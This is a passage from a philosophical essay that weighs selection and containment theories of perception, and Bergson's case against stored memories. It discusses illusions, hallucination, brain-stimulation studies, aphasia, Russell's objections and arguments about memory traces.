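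Lynne Rudder Baker, in her review of *Saving God*, admires this alternative to theories of inner representation, but she objects to the idea that the appearances existed before any perceivers evolved. The look of a grieving person couldn't have existed before anyone grieved. Her objection is right about Johnston's suggestion that a fixed stock of appearances limited which nervous systems could evolve. Johnston can still say that a grieving face now has a look that an onlooker picks up. The cat is harder for him to explain, because only the interests of cats make the sphere look like prey. If the appearance exists only in relation to a certain type of nervous system, that nervous system helps make it what it is.

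### Objects and copies

The main reason for holding any of these views is that experience does not seem to involve copies. Someone who carefully describes the experience of looking at a lamp will mention the lamp's colour, shape and position. *Phenomenal Presence* (2018) reports wide agreement that what an experience is like depends largely on features that appear to belong to its objects. A selection theorist holds that these features appear to belong to the lamp because they do belong to it.

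But a containment theorist expects the same thing. Someone absorbed in a weather report thinks about rain, not ink, because readers attend to what the words mean. A brain state that represented a lamp would likewise make its owner aware of a lamp, not of a brain state. Hallucinated objects can also seem to be out in the room when they are not.

A second argument is that a copy would need a perceiver. If seeing a lamp meant having a picture of it in the head, something in the head would have to look at the picture, presumably using another picture, and so on without end. This regress refutes the idea of an inner spectator, but few containment theorists now believe in one. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms and opens a switch without anything having to look at the strip. Similarly, seeing the lamp could consist in being in the right brain state, without anything having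 to look at that state.

Bergson would ask why being in such a state should feel like anything. He thought he could avoid the question because his theory treats perception as matter with something taken away, and taking something away is less mysterious than creating it. But a tinted window also lets through some of the light and stops the rest, and it doesn't perceive anything. Bergson replies that only a body with a real choice of action perceives. His explanation then depends on choice rather than subtraction, and he has not explained why choice should bring experience with it.

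### Illusions

If perception only picks out what is there, it is hard to explain how people can be wrong about what they see. A selection theorist can easily explain some illusions. A straight stick looks bent in water because the water bends the light, and a camera records the same bend. The theorist can say that the observer correctly picks out how the stick looks from that position and is wrong only in judging that the stick itself is bent.

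The Müller-Lyer figure is a harder case. It consists of two equal lines, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with the heads reversed, so that they open outwards. The second line looks longer, although the two are also equal on the retina. Bergson attributed every kind of illusion to memory, and the psychologist Richard Gregory later offered a similar explanation. He proposed that such figures trigger habits that people acquire from looking at the corners of rooms and buildings. But a habit is a general rule, which the brain here applies to a figure that the person may never have seen before. The extra length is in neither this figure nor a past one from which the brain could fetch it.

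An older illusion is an even bigger problem for the selection view. Someone who stares at a waterfall for a minute and then looks at the rocks beside it sees them drift upwards without appearing to get any higher. Nothing in the world both moves and stays put, so there is no such object to select. The usual explanation is that neurons tuned to downward motion have become less responsive, which upsets their balance with those tuned to upward motion. Holt dealt with error by giving erroneous objects a place in reality alongside all the others. This saves the selection view, but if reality includes rocks that both move and stay put, the view puts no limit on what anyone could perceive.

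### A star that no longer exists

Astronomers could observe the blue star Sanduleak −69 202, in a small neighbouring galaxy about 160,000 light-years away, until they saw it explode in February 1987. The explosion had happened about 160,000 years earlier, so everyone who had ever looked at the star through a telescope had been looking at something that no longer existed.

People usually conclude from such cases that a visual experience comes at the end of a chain of causes and is not direct acquaintance with the object, either as it was when the light left it or as it is now. Broad listed this conclusion among the assumptions that most educated people shared in 1949.

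One reply is that the astronomers perceived only the light that had reached them. Bergson comes close to this, since he thinks an object acts on everything around it and a perceiver intercepts part of that action. The store from which perception selects would then be present after all. But this reply implies that the astronomers did not perceive a star, and that nobody perceives a lamp across the room, because its light also takes time to arrive, about ten billionths of a second for three metres.

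It is better to say that they saw the star as it had been. Edwin Holt, in *Response and Cognition II* (1915), allowed the objects of consciousness to be past, present or future, and the ordinary idea of seeing does not require the object and the experience to be simultaneous. A selection theorist who takes this view must accept that a person can be aware of something in the past. In this case an unbroken physical signal connects the past event with the observer, but there is no such signal in Bergson's theory of recall.

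### Hallucination

In a hallucination, the object a person seems to see is not there, so selection theorists have to either find an object elsewhere that the person is aware of or say that the person is aware of nothing.

Bergson can again use memory to explain hallucinations. A man who hallucinates a dagger has seen daggers, and his mind has mistaken a remembered dagger for a present one. This explanation works less well for people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who begin to hallucinate after losing their sight, because they often see detailed faces that they do not recognise. Perhaps the faces are made up of remembered parts, but then something has to put the parts together in an arrangement that never occurred in the past.

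Holt observed that a person who hallucinates adjusts his body to the absent thing as if it were there, and concluded that in some sense it is there, like an object in a mirror. The comparison doesn't help him, because people looking in a mirror see a real object that seems to be in the wrong place, while a hallucinated dagger need not be any real dagger. If the body can respond in exactly the right way without a dagger, then a dagger is not needed to explain the response.

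On Johnston's view, as Speaks (2006) explains it in *Johnston on hallucination and direct realism*, someone who sees a dagger is aware of a particular thing that has a complex of qualities, such as a shape, a colour and a position. Someone who hallucinates is aware of the complex alone, without any thing that has it. This explains why a hallucination can introduce a person to a new quality, such as Johnston's example of a supersaturated red, but not to a new individual.

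The length of an address depends on the size of the store. Three bits are enough to pick out one of eight stored pictures, but a store of every possible million-bit picture would need million-bit addresses. Each address would then hold as much information as the picture itself, so the store would be unnecessary. Johnston's complexes of qualities include every scene that anyone could hallucinate, so a brain state that singles out one of them must specify all its detail. Johnston could fairly reply that his theory concerns what people are aware of, not where the detail comes from. In that case, it is compatible with the containment view of brain states.

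### Electrodes in the visual cortex

Brain stimulation allows a better test than spontaneous hallucination because the experimenter decides when and where it happens. It is also the closest equivalent in perception to the removal test. Closing the eyes stops the object's influence and changes the brain state too, but an electrode can produce part of the brain state of seeing without an object to see.

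*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex* (Fernández et al., 2021) describes a completely blind 57-year-old woman who had 96 tiny electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. Current through a single electrode could make her see a spot of light, and this took about 67 millionths of an amp on average. When the researchers used several electrodes at once, she could tell the spots apart, identify some letters and recognise the boundaries of objects. The researchers chose the letters by choosing which electrodes to stimulate, without using light from any letter.

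In *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (1992), Salzman, Murasugi, Britten and colleagues had sighted monkeys watch a cloud of flickering dots, some of which moved together, and report which of two opposite directions they moved in. Before each experiment, the researchers placed an electrode among neurons that responded most to one of the two directions. They passed a current through it on a randomly chosen half of the trials. The current changed the monkeys' choices significantly in 89 of 139 experiments, and in 86 of those 89 it made them choose the direction those neurons responded to most more often. This direction differed between electrode sites, so a general habit of choosing one direction can't explain the result.

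The monkeys could not report what they saw, and the current may have changed their decision without changing how the dots looked. This would make no difference to Holt, who held that responding to motion is the same as being aware of it. Others will give more weight to the blind woman's case, because she described seeing spots of light.

Bergson could answer even her case. The spot in the upper left could be a readiness to look towards the upper left, which the current sets off without an object. But she reported seeing light, and on his theory that light must have come from somewhere. No light was reaching her brain from the present world, so he would have to say that it came from her memories of sight. The experiment neither suggests this nor rules it out.

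The results count less against the idea that selection happens inside the brain. The electrode may start activity that spreads through the visual system, and the tissue beneath it could select states elsewhere in the brain. The evidence is also limited to spots, outlines and the direction of moving dots, which are much simpler than a view of a furnished room.

### The same brain state with and without the object

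Philosophers have long used hallucination in a more ambitious argument, which would rule out direct contact with objects even in ordinary seeing. Speaks reconstructs the version that Johnston discusses, roughly as follows:

1. A person who hallucinates is aware of something.
2. Her brain state is enough, by itself, for that awareness.
3. Someone who really sees an object could be in the same brain state.
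4. The person who sees therefore has the same awareness.
5. She has no second awareness in addition to it.
6. She is therefore aware only of what she could be aware of in a hallucination.
7. Every case of seeing could have a matching hallucination.
8. Nobody who sees is therefore ever aware of anything more than a hallucination could provide.

Step 2 is crucial, and the blind woman's spots of light partly support it. The argument for it is that a brain state has no access to its own causes. If the same state sometimes led to awareness of a lamp and sometimes to awareness of something else, it would somehow have to be sensitive to whether there had been a lamp at the start of the process.

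Disjunctivists deny step 2. They hold that seeing a lamp and hallucinating one are different kinds of state, with no visual experience in common, even when the person can't tell them apart. They are called disjunctivists because they say that when someone seems to see a lamp, either she sees one or she merely seems to. On their view, seeing includes the lamp itself, so it can't occur without one.

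Johnston offers the best defence of rejecting step 2, though he is not a disjunctivist, since he thinks the two cases share the complex of qualities. He argues that seeing is the whole physical process, from the lamp through the light and the eye to the brain, rather than an effect the brain produces at the end of it. Whether someone is seeing can therefore depend on how the last brain state was caused, even if nothing in that state reflects the difference. In the same way, a perfect forgery can be physically identical to a genuine banknote, yet only the genuine note is money, because of how each was made.

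Johnston's defence comes close to the claim that the machinery of conscious experience extends into the world. In *Minding the Body*, Hanna describes the philosopher Andy Clark's case against this claim. Clark finds no decisive argument for it and concludes that the machinery is probably all in the brain and nervous system. Hanna agrees that the claim is probably false. Their judgement is about where the burden of proof lies, and Johnston could accept it as applied to what an experience is like while still holding that seeing a lamp requires a lamp.

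Disjunctivists find it hard to explain why seeing and hallucinating can be so alike. Johnston gives the example of a patient in an operating theatre who passes from seeing to hallucinating without noticing any change. Some disjunctivists say that to hallucinate a lamp is just for it to seem, falsely, that one is seeing a lamp. But people sometimes know that they are hallucinating, and the lamp still looks yellow to them. The natural explanation is that the shared brain state accounts for the yellow look in both cases. A disjunctivist can reject this explanation for seeing only by claiming that the brain produces the look in hallucination while the lamp supplies it in seeing.

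The selection theorist has the better case, though, about which lamp a person sees. If someone had swapped the lamp for an identical one, she would be seeing a different lamp, but her brain state could be exactly the same, just as the photograph of one identical twin could look the same if it were of the other.

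## Memory recall: Bergson's case against stored memories

A selection theorist can explain perception by pointing to the lamp in the room. But when someone remembers a lamp that was thrown out ten years ago, the theorist has no lamp to point to. Only the person's body is present both then and now, so the obvious conclusion is that the body, most likely the brain, has kept something of the lamp.

Bergson chose memory as his test case even though it seemed to favour his opponents. He admits in *Matter and Memory* that observation can't settle the dispute between his theory of perception and its rival while an object is present, because both predict the same results. In memory the object is absent, so the predictions differ. If brain activity is enough to produce the sight of a lamp, repeating that activity without the lamp should be enough to produce the memory. But if recall needs the brain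 even though the brain doesn't store memories, then the brain probably only prepares the body for action in perception too. He expected the evidence to come mainly from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, on which doctors had already published many case reports.

### Habit, recollection and pure memory

Bergson accepts part of the view that memories are stored. A pupil who reads a poem repeatedly can learn to recite it. Her recitation follows a fixed order, takes a certain time, and doesn't show when she learned the poem. Bergson calls this habit memory and agrees that the body stores it as mechanisms for movement. But the pupil may also remember her third reading of the poem. That reading happened once, on a particular day, and she can think of it in an instant. Bergson calls this recollection and considers it different in kind from habit memory. Perri (2014), in *Bergson's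 Philosophy of Memory*, notes that the neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum credits Bergson as one of the first to recognise the difference.

The difference doesn't show that recollections are outside the brain, because a physical thing can record the past in more than one way. An old inn may have a doorstep worn hollow by thousands of feet and a guest book with a dated entry that took a minute to write.

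Bergson holds that recollection draws on what he calls pure memory, a person's entire past, which survives unconsciously, occupies no space, and does nothing by itself. When part of it can help with what the person is doing, that part develops into an image, which is a present state with effects in the body. Bergson draws this as a cone standing on its point. The base is the whole past, the point is the body at the present moment, and each level in between contains the same past in more or less detail. Since the whole past survives, the theory has to explain forgetting, and Bergson's explanation is that the brain keeps out whatever is of no use.

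Bergson argues for pure memory partly from the way pain fades. A severe pain that fades becomes a slight pain, never the memory of a severe one, so a memory cannot be just a weak sensation. This is a good objection to David Hume, who thought memories were fainter copies of experiences. It doesn't affect the view that a memory is a lasting change in the brain, because such a change need not resemble a pain. Bergson himself observes that a hypnotist can make people feel hot by telling them they are, although the words do not resemble heat.

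Bergson also compares the past to rooms we can't currently see. People believe that those rooms exist, and he sees no better reason to deny that past experiences exist when nobody is recalling them. The cases differ, though, because we can go and look at the rooms but can't go back to last year. Bergson answers that a person's whole past shows in their character. But this doesn't show that the past still exists, since the shape of a valley also reflects thousands of years of rain that no longer exists.

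Finally, he cites dreams that bring back forgotten scenes from childhood, and people who nearly drowned and said afterwards that their whole lives had passed before them. Such reports suggest that people keep more than they can normally recall, but they don't show that anyone keeps everything, or keeps it outside the brain.

### The motor frame

Bergson still has to explain why brain damage interferes with memory. In his lecture "The Soul and the Body", he compares a brain state to a picture frame, which excludes pictures of the wrong size or shape but would fit many different pictures. Similarly, the brain prepares a movement or posture, and any recollection that could lead to that movement can enter. His example is trying to remember a forgotten name. People go through the alphabet, silently and then aloud, trying one starting position of the mouth after another until the name fits one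 of them.

Bergson found evidence for this in hearing. Speech in an unknown language sounds like continuous noise, while someone who knows the language hears separate words. Bergson thought that the listener follows along with slight, unfinished movements of speech, which mark the main divisions of the sentence. He called these movements the motor diagram. Patients with word deafness can hear sounds but don't understand words. One patient heard a clock strike but couldn't count the strokes, and others understood a word only when the speaker divided it into syllables. Bergson inferred that the injury might have damaged the motor diagram and left the memories of words intact.

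The frame leaves too much open. Suppose eight equally likely names would fit the position of the mouth, and the person says the right one. As with the eight stored pictures, the choice takes 3 bits, and something has to supply them before the tongue moves. If the brain supplies them, its state already distinguishes the right name from the other seven, so only one recollection fitted. If pure memory supplies them, it isn't powerless, because it affects what a muscle does. Bergson needs the second answer, but he says only that a memory borrows its life from present action, which doesn't explain how the person comes to say one name rather than another.

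### One word in many voices

Most people have heard the word "bread" thousands of times, in different voices and different sentences. If the brain stored sounds as a phonograph does, Bergson argues, it would hold thousands of recordings of the word, yet people remember a single word. A brain that used one of the recordings would need some reason to prefer it. A stranger's pronunciation would match none of them exactly, so it would only add another recording. He makes the same argument about a friend's face, which looks slightly different each time.

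This rules out a phonograph in the head, but a store can combine many examples without keeping any of them. Suppose that it holds one number, w, for some feature of the word. When the person hears the word for the nth time, with the value xₙ, the number changes according to the rule

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − wₙ₋₁)/n.

At every stage, w is the average of all the values so far, although the store only ever holds w and a count. If the values vary independently around a typical value with standard deviation σ, the average of n values usually differs from the typical value by about σ/√n, which is σ/100 after 10,000 hearings. The store can then classify a word spoken in a new voice by finding the word whose averages are closest.

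The method works only with suitable features, since averaging the raw sound waves would blur them together. A tune in a higher key consists of different notes, but the ratios between their frequencies are the same, so a mechanism that responds to ratios treats both versions as one tune. Bergson says that only an active memory, not an inert record, could discover such a likeness. But his own motor diagram lets a listener follow the same word in different voices and at different pitches, and he describes it as largely automatic and open to damage by brain injury. Although he adds that it involves some elementary mental effort, he has given a bodily mechanism much of the ability that this argument denies to the brain.

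Pure memory also has the problem of numbers. It preserves every occasion on which the person heard "bread", so Bergson must also explain how thousands of memories yield one word. He says that the memories contract towards the point of the cone and keep what they have in common, which is abstraction again.

An average of many occasions loses the details of each one, yet people can recall such details. A woman might remember how her grandfather said "bread" one Christmas. A storage theorist therefore needs some record of single occasions as well as a record of what they share.

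### The order in which words disappear

In progressive aphasia, patients lose more words as the disease advances. According to Bergson, proper names usually go first, then common nouns, then adjectives, and verbs last. The disease can have many causes, and it can begin anywhere in the relevant part of the brain and spread in any direction. If each word were stored in its own group of cells, the order should depend on where the damage fell, but he says it is always the same.

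Bergson explains the order in which words are lost by how easily the body can act them out. A verb names an action, which people can mimic. An adjective has to be acted out through a verb, a common noun through an adjective and a verb, and a proper name through all three. As the brain weakens, the words that take the most steps to act out are lost first.

But a word need not have its own group of cells. Suppose that it depends on k independent links in different parts of the brain, any one of which is enough for recall, and that the disease destroys each link with probability d. Then

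P(word lost) = dᵏ.

If half the links are lost, a word with one link has a 50% chance of being lost, compared with about 6% for a word with four. Proper names plausibly have few links. Nothing about a man suggests that his name is Baker, while "cut" is linked to knives, scissors, bread and a movement of the hand. Scattered damage would then tend to remove names first, wherever it began. This explanation agrees with Bergson that the order in which words are lost reflects how hard each is to recall, but it still places the words in the brain.

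The order is also less regular than he believed. Neurologists have since described many patients, often with damage to the frontal lobe, who find verbs harder than nouns. These patients are a particular problem for his explanation that we reach a noun through a verb, because someone who cannot reach the verb should not be able to reach the noun. Bergson's argument does succeed against the theory, common in the 1890s, that each word had its own deposit in the cortex.

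### Words that come back

Aphasic patients sometimes recover a word that seemed lost for good when they feel a strong emotion, are given the first syllable, or are simply encouraged. Some use the missing word while trying to explain what they mean in other words. Bergson asks how any of this could happen if the injury had destroyed the tissue that contained the word.

A word stored in destroyed tissue couldn't come back, but the word may have been in tissue that the injury spared. A damaged connection might deliver a signal slightly too weak to produce the word, and a syllable or a moment of excitement might strengthen it enough. Healthy people have a milder version of this trouble when a name is on the tip of their tongue. These cases do show that failing to recall something doesn't prove it is lost, which doctors overlooked when they took their patients' silence as evidence that memories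 had been destroyed.

Bergson admits that some patients seem to have lost definite groups of memories. His theory can explain these cases too, since he can say that the memories survive but no longer have a motor frame to enter. He can therefore count a word's return as evidence that memories survive without counting a permanent loss as evidence against it. A storage theorist can also explain both outcomes, by saying that access failed temporarily when a word returns and that the memory was destroyed when it doesn't. So the case reports cannot settle the question as Bergson had hoped. The storage theorist can at least look for the difference by examining whether tissue was spared or destroyed.

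### The search for "Prendergast"

In his essay "Intellectual Effort", Bergson contrasts easy recall with difficult recall. When people recite a familiar verse, each word brings up the next. But he thinks people who struggle to remember something start with a "dynamic scheme", a compact idea that indicates how to rebuild the images but isn't made of them.

Bergson's main example is his own attempt to remember the name of Thomas Prendergast, who devised a language-teaching method. He began with an impression of strangeness and barbarism, like the sight of a bird of prey seizing its victim. He later traced this partly to the French verb *prendre*, "to take", and partly to Arbogaste, a name he had met when studying Roman history. The letters d and r also came to him, less as sounds than as a direction to try. He wrongly took them for the first letters of the name and began adding vowels. Then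 he suddenly remembered that the name was in a note in a book on memory, and looked it up.

Bergson found a similar process in Alfred Binet's study of people who play chess without seeing the board. These players rebuilt each position from the history of the game, and they remembered a bishop as a slanting force rather than a piece of wood. Hippolyte Taine had supposed that such players look at a picture of each board in an inner mirror, but Binet's players told him a clear picture of the pieces would get in their way.

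These examples count against the theory that recall is only a chain of images, but not against storage. Bergson says that the scheme is as complete as the image it leads to, although its parts are not yet separate. A compressed file also fits this description, and the chess players' knowledge of the rules would then do part of what a decompression program does. Bergson could reply that the scheme is in the mind and not the brain, but we can't tell whether that is true from what the effort of recall feels like.

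He eventually got the name by reading it on paper. His earlier mistakes are easy to explain if the memory store was physical and imperfect. He put two letters in the wrong place and came up with a similar name from another context, which are the kinds of errors we'd expect when memories overlap. If every reading of "Prendergast" had survived intact in pure memory, the errors would have to arise as the memory became an image.

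### Where the past is kept

In the lecture, Bergson addresses the question of where memories are if they are not in the brain. He replies that "where" applies only to bodies. Photographic plates need a box, but nobody can see or touch a recollection, so he doubts that it needs a container. If his audience insists on one, he will say metaphorically that recollections are in the mind.

In *Matter and Memory*, Bergson adds that storing memories in the brain wouldn't explain how the past survives. The brain must itself last from one moment to the next to preserve them, so he thinks the storage theorist already grants to matter the survival of the past that she denies to mind. This argument confuses the survival of a thing with the survival of its history. If someone scratched a table in 1990, the table and the scratch can still exist even though the act of scratching is over. Storing a memory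 requires only that kind of lasting mark.

Bergson's positive argument for the survival of the past starts from the word "conversation":

1. When a speaker reaches the last syllable, the earlier syllables are past.
2. The speaker is nevertheless conscious of the whole word, so the past syllables are still present to the mind.
3. The same is true of the whole sentence, and no exact line divides the present from the past.
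4. A person's life resembles one long sentence with commas but no full stops, so the whole of it is still there.

The last step doesn't follow. Day and night are different even though there is no exact line between them. People also forget the beginning of a long sentence before they reach the end. Brain activity that outlasts a sound by a few seconds could explain how they hear a whole word, but it wouldn't support the claim that their childhood survives.

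In *Bergson on Memory*, Ansell-Pearson (2010) describes Bergson's position as the view that memories are in time, not in the brain, and that time isn't a thing with contents. This is reasonable insofar as it denies that the past must be stored somewhere. Philosophers who believe past events are as real as present ones would say that the coronation of Elizabeth II is in June 1953, in Westminster Abbey, and needs no other location.

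A fairer question for Bergson is how the past affects the present. Suppose a woman who attended the coronation writes down what she remembers. Something must explain why her pen records that event rather than another. Bergson cannot dismiss this question as a confusion of time with space, because it concerns influence, and the pen is in space. Light connected astronomers to the star that no longer existed, but Bergson describes nothing that connects the coronation to her hand. In *Memory and Brain*, Petit (2019) argues that newer neuroscience casts doubt on, and even contradicts, the idea of a pure memory without any material basis. Bergson's explanation would have this gap even without that evidence.

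### Russell's criticisms

Bertrand Russell attacked Bergson's account of the past in a 1912 paper. *The Philosophy of Bergson* (Russell and Carr, 1914) reprints it with a reply by H. Wildon Carr and Russell's answer. Russell admired Bergson's distinction between habit and recollection but thought the theory built on it rested on two mistakes.

Russell first objects to Bergson's definition of the past as what no longer acts and the present as what is acting. He says the definition is circular because "no longer" already means "in the past". It also makes the past essentially inactive, which implies that the present is the only moment that has ever contained any activity. This is absurd, because every past moment was active when it happened.

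Bergson could give up the definition and keep most of his theory. Few people can say what "past" means without using a tense or a word such as "earlier", and Russell himself relies on the ordinary notion of time. But without the definition, Bergson loses a convenient way to make the past's survival sound plausible. He says that the past may only have ceased to be useful, not to exist. Old tools can stop being useful and still exist, but he needs a separate argument that past events are like them.

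Russell also charges that Bergson confuses the act of remembering with the event remembered. When Russell thinks of the old Campanile in Venice, which fell down in 1902, his thought occurs in the present although the tower is gone. If the two were identical, the tower would still exist inside his head. He thinks Bergson mistakes the difference between perceiving and recollecting, which both happen in the present, for the difference between present and past.

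Carr replied that Bergson's realism about perception already separates knowing from what is known. Bergson intends the two to be identical in intuition, the direct knowledge a living consciousness has of itself, so Carr saw no confusion there. Russell answered that this only restates the doctrine. A defence would have to show that remembering is identical with what someone remembers.

Bergson's wording partly supports Russell's charge. Perri finds that Bergson uses "memory" and "recollection" sometimes for the act of representing a past event and sometimes for the event itself, and also uses "memory" for the whole of the preserved past. But the charge doesn't hold against everything Bergson wrote about memory, because he distinguishes pure memory from the memory-image and says plainly that the image is a present state.

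Russell's distinction is a stronger objection to the argument that the past survives. If a present thought can be about a tower that no longer exists, remembering the tower is no evidence that the past still exists. This doesn't show that the brain stores anything or explain what makes a present thought a memory of that tower.

### Trumbull and Robbins

The philosopher Victoria Trumbull defended Bergson's view in 2025 in *Memory is not stored in the brain*. She argues that storage is a metaphor that neuroscientists now take literally. They match brain activity with people's reports of remembering, but nobody has observed a stored memory. In her view, researchers who interpret this match as storage have already assumed that mental states and brain states are equivalent. She compares them to someone who concludes that walking is stored in footprints, or a sonata in a piano.

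Trumbull is right that correlation doesn't prove storage, but her comparisons give her argument little support. Footprints don't contain walking, but they do record a walk. A tracker can tell from them which way someone went and sometimes whether they limped. A piano doesn't normally contain a sonata, but the paper roll of a player piano can. Bergson himself used such rolls to explain how the spinal cord holds actions ready for use. Researchers can also test a storage theory without assuming that mind and brain are equivalent. They need only assume that a lasting physical change might help cause later recall, and then interfere with that change.

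Kevin Rigley, a reader who replied beneath Trumbull's article, pointed out that few storage theorists believe in finished memories stored like files in the brain. They think that lasting patterns and dispositions allow the brain to reconstruct an event. Trumbull also objects, correctly, that storage doesn't explain why remembering is conscious, but placing memory in time doesn't explain this either. Her larger aim is religious as well as psychological. Her Oxford thesis, *On the memory of the soul*, combines Bergson with Augustine to argue from recollection to an immaterial soul.

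In Footnotes2Plato's conversation *The Mind is Not the Brain*, Trumbull also argues that the brain would need a static snapshot of an experience to encode it, whereas both experience and brain activity are continuous. But a record doesn't have to consist of snapshots. The groove of a vinyl disc is a continuous curve that follows a continuous sound. Snapshots can also capture a continuous signal. According to the sampling theorem, a signal with no frequencies above B hertz can in principle be recovered exactly from evenly spaced samples taken more than 2B times per second. A compact disc uses 44,100 samples per second, which covers the range of human hearing.

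In *Is Experience Stored in the Brain?*, Stephen Robbins (2020) develops a similar argument in more detail. He criticizes a model by Morris Moscovitch and colleagues, in which the brain breaks an event into features, stores them in different parts of the cortex, and uses another region as an index to reassemble them. Robbins asks how this could work for an event such as stirring coffee, which includes a swirling surface, the clink of the spoon, and a steady relation between the energy of the stirring and its frequency. He says that such properties exist only over time, so static features cannot capture them.

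His example of energy and frequency is less troublesome than he thinks. For a weight bouncing on a spring, with mass m, stiffness k, displacement x and velocity v, the energy and frequency are

E = ½mv² + ½kx² and f = (1/2π)√(k/m).

The values at a single moment therefore fix the ratio E/f. The same principle applies to a spoon in a cup, though that case is more complicated. Robbins could object that velocity makes sense only over time. That is true of the motion itself, but a static state can represent change, just as a speedometer needle that doesn't move can show a steady speed.

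Robbins objects more generally that storage theorists treat time as a row of instants, so that the past vanishes and the brain has to save it. But then the brain would also exist only for an instant, and its activity could not hold one moment together with the next. He proposes instead that the whole material world has a "primary memory" because its motion is indivisible. On this view, the brain works like the beam that makes a hologram visible, picking out an event in the world, or in the past, without containing a copy of it.

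Someone who believes the brain stores memories can accept that brain activity takes time, and even that no process divides into instants, without concluding that last year still exists. Robbins also argues that an experience of a coffee cup cannot be stored in the brain because the cup is outside it. But a photograph stores an image of a cup that is outside the photograph, so the cup's location does not show that the brain cannot store the experience.

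Some of his evidence is hard for his own side to explain. Memory loss after an injury often affects recent years more than the distant past, a pattern that Théodule Ribot described in the nineteenth century. Robbins objects that if a chemical process gradually strengthened memories, it would have to go on for decades. This is a fair objection to one theory of storage, but it is difficult to explain the pattern at all in terms of a motor frame. Someone needs much the same words and gestures to describe last summer as to describe a summer in childhood, so damage to the frame should affect both about equally.

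Robbins also mentions people who can describe almost any day of their lives in detail, and infers that nothing has to be lost. But psychologists had already found in 2013 that people with this ability form false memories about as readily as anyone else, so their recall isn't a direct view of a perfect record.

The hologram comparison has a further difficulty. To recall one afternoon among thousands, the brain must produce the particular wave that selects that afternoon. Unless the past itself can determine which wave the brain produces, the brain must have kept something from that afternoon that does, even if only an address.

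## What a memory trace would have to carry

Whatever the brain kept from that afternoon would be a memory trace, or engram. A memory trace is a lasting change, left by an experience, that helps cause later recall of that experience. The idea goes back at least to Plato, who compared memories to the marks of a seal ring in wax. But a trace need not work like a wax impression. A knot in a handkerchief can remind someone to buy bread, although it has nothing in common with bread and could just as well be a reminder to buy stamps. Some philosophers deny that remembering requires a trace. Others accept traces but think they work more like the knot than the wax impression.

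### The painter

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the best-known argument for traces in 1966. They imagine a man who sets out to paint an imaginary country scene. His parents recognise the view from a house where the family lived many years earlier. The painter doesn't remember the house and thinks he made the scene up. Martin and Deutscher hold that he is still remembering, because the only reasonable explanation of the picture is that he once saw the view. Their conclusion, the causal theory of memory, is that people remember something only if their experience of it helped to produce their present account of it.

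De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, points out that a deductive proof of the theory would need the premise that nobody remembers an event unless the experience of it caused the recollection, and that premise is the theory itself. He reads the painter argument as an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how much accurate detail the picture contains. A painter who got a crooked chimney, a blue gate and eleven apple trees all in the right places could hardly have done so by coincidence, as one who painted only a cottage beside a tree might have.

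But a causal connection is not enough for remembering. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, retell another of Martin and Deutscher's examples, in which Kent has an accident and describes it to Gray. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Gray then repeats the story to Kent, who can now describe the first accident again. The first accident is a cause of Kent's new description, by way of Gray, but Kent has only relearned what happened.

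Martin and Deutscher considered requiring the chain to stay inside the person's body, but rejected this for two reasons. A student who burns chemical formulae into his palm with a hot needle, and feels the scars during an examination, isn't remembering the textbook, although the chain never leaves his body. There could also be creatures who remember as we do, but only while they carry a metal box they receive at birth. So a trace could in principle be outside the body, if it plays the right part in recall.

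In Martin and Deutscher's last example, a hypnotist at a birthday party leaves one guest prone to a state in which she believes whatever people tell her. If a friend later describes the party to her while she is in that state, she will give an accurate account of it. The party caused the state and the state helped to cause the account, but she is only repeating what her friend told her. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher require the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, as the groove of a gramophone record is of the music. Sutton and Windhorst explain that the trace must have at least as many features as there are details the person can relate, but it need not be a perfect likeness.

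Sarah Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, thinks this asks for too much. The guest's suggestible state represents nothing about the party, so requiring a trace to represent the event, without specifying how, would be enough to exclude it. The example may support only a weaker requirement, that the trace vary with the event. The suggestible state fails because it would have been the same whatever had happened at the party, and a false description would have led to a false account. An address would meet the weaker requirement, because it varies with the item it selects.

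### Causes that skip the interval

Martin and Deutscher thought that anyone who accepts the causal theory must also accept traces, because an event can't have an effect years later without something in between. Bertrand Russell had already questioned this. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) he described "mnemic causation", in which a past experience directly helps to cause a present memory. Someone smells peat smoke and remembers an earlier occasion when he smelled it. As far as anyone had observed, the cause of the memory consisted of the smoke now and the earlier occasion, so the law has the form

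A, B, C, … in the past, together with X now, cause Y now.

Nobody had observed a trace, and Russell thought science could state such laws without inferring one to fill the gap. The earlier occasion must have happened, but it doesn't have to survive, unlike the contents of Bergson's pure memory.

Wittgenstein (1967), in *Zettel*, describes a man who makes marks on paper while he listens to a text, and later recites the text while running his eyes over them. The marks aren't writing, and no rule connects them with the words. But he can't recite without them, and if somebody alters or destroys a few, he hesitates or gets stuck. Wittgenstein says that the text isn't stored in the marks, and asks why it should be stored in the nervous system.

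The jottings are not an argument against traces in general, because they are a lasting change that helps cause the recitation. If the example succeeds, it shows that a trace can be necessary for recall without recording what the person recalls. Whether it succeeds depends on whether different texts can lead to the same marks. If each text leads to different marks, the marks could serve as addresses, and an observer could list which marks go with which text. If two texts can lead to exactly the same marks, something else must determine which one the man recites.

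A neuroscientist would look for that something in the man's brain, but Wittgenstein was willing to stop looking. He also imagines seeds that always produce the kind of plant they came from, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant, so we could predict what will grow only from the seed's history. He suggests that our thoughts might arise in this way, as if out of chaos. He wrote this before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and biologists who kept looking inside seeds found differences between those of different plants.

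Norman Malcolm at first denied that talk of remembering implies anything about causes. By 1977 he accepted that it does, but he still rejected memory traces. Suppose a man says a boat capsized last week, and when a friend asks how he knows, he answers that he saw it happen. He has given a cause of his present knowledge, yet it would be strange to ask him whether he is certain that a causal process has been going on ever since. Malcolm infers that phrases like "because of" and "due to" don't imply a continuous process linking the past event to the present.

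He is right about the words, but De Brigard replies that an explanation can be good enough for one question and useless for another. If a man dies after swallowing cyanide, the cyanide explains his death. But if the woman beside him also swallowed cyanide and lived, the explanation has to mention what happened in their bodies afterwards. Suppose Mary stood next to Malcolm's witness and saw the boat capsize as clearly as he did, but can't remember it. The capsizing can't explain the difference between them. Perhaps Mary wasn't paying attention, or just afterwards somebody gave her a drug that causes amnesia.

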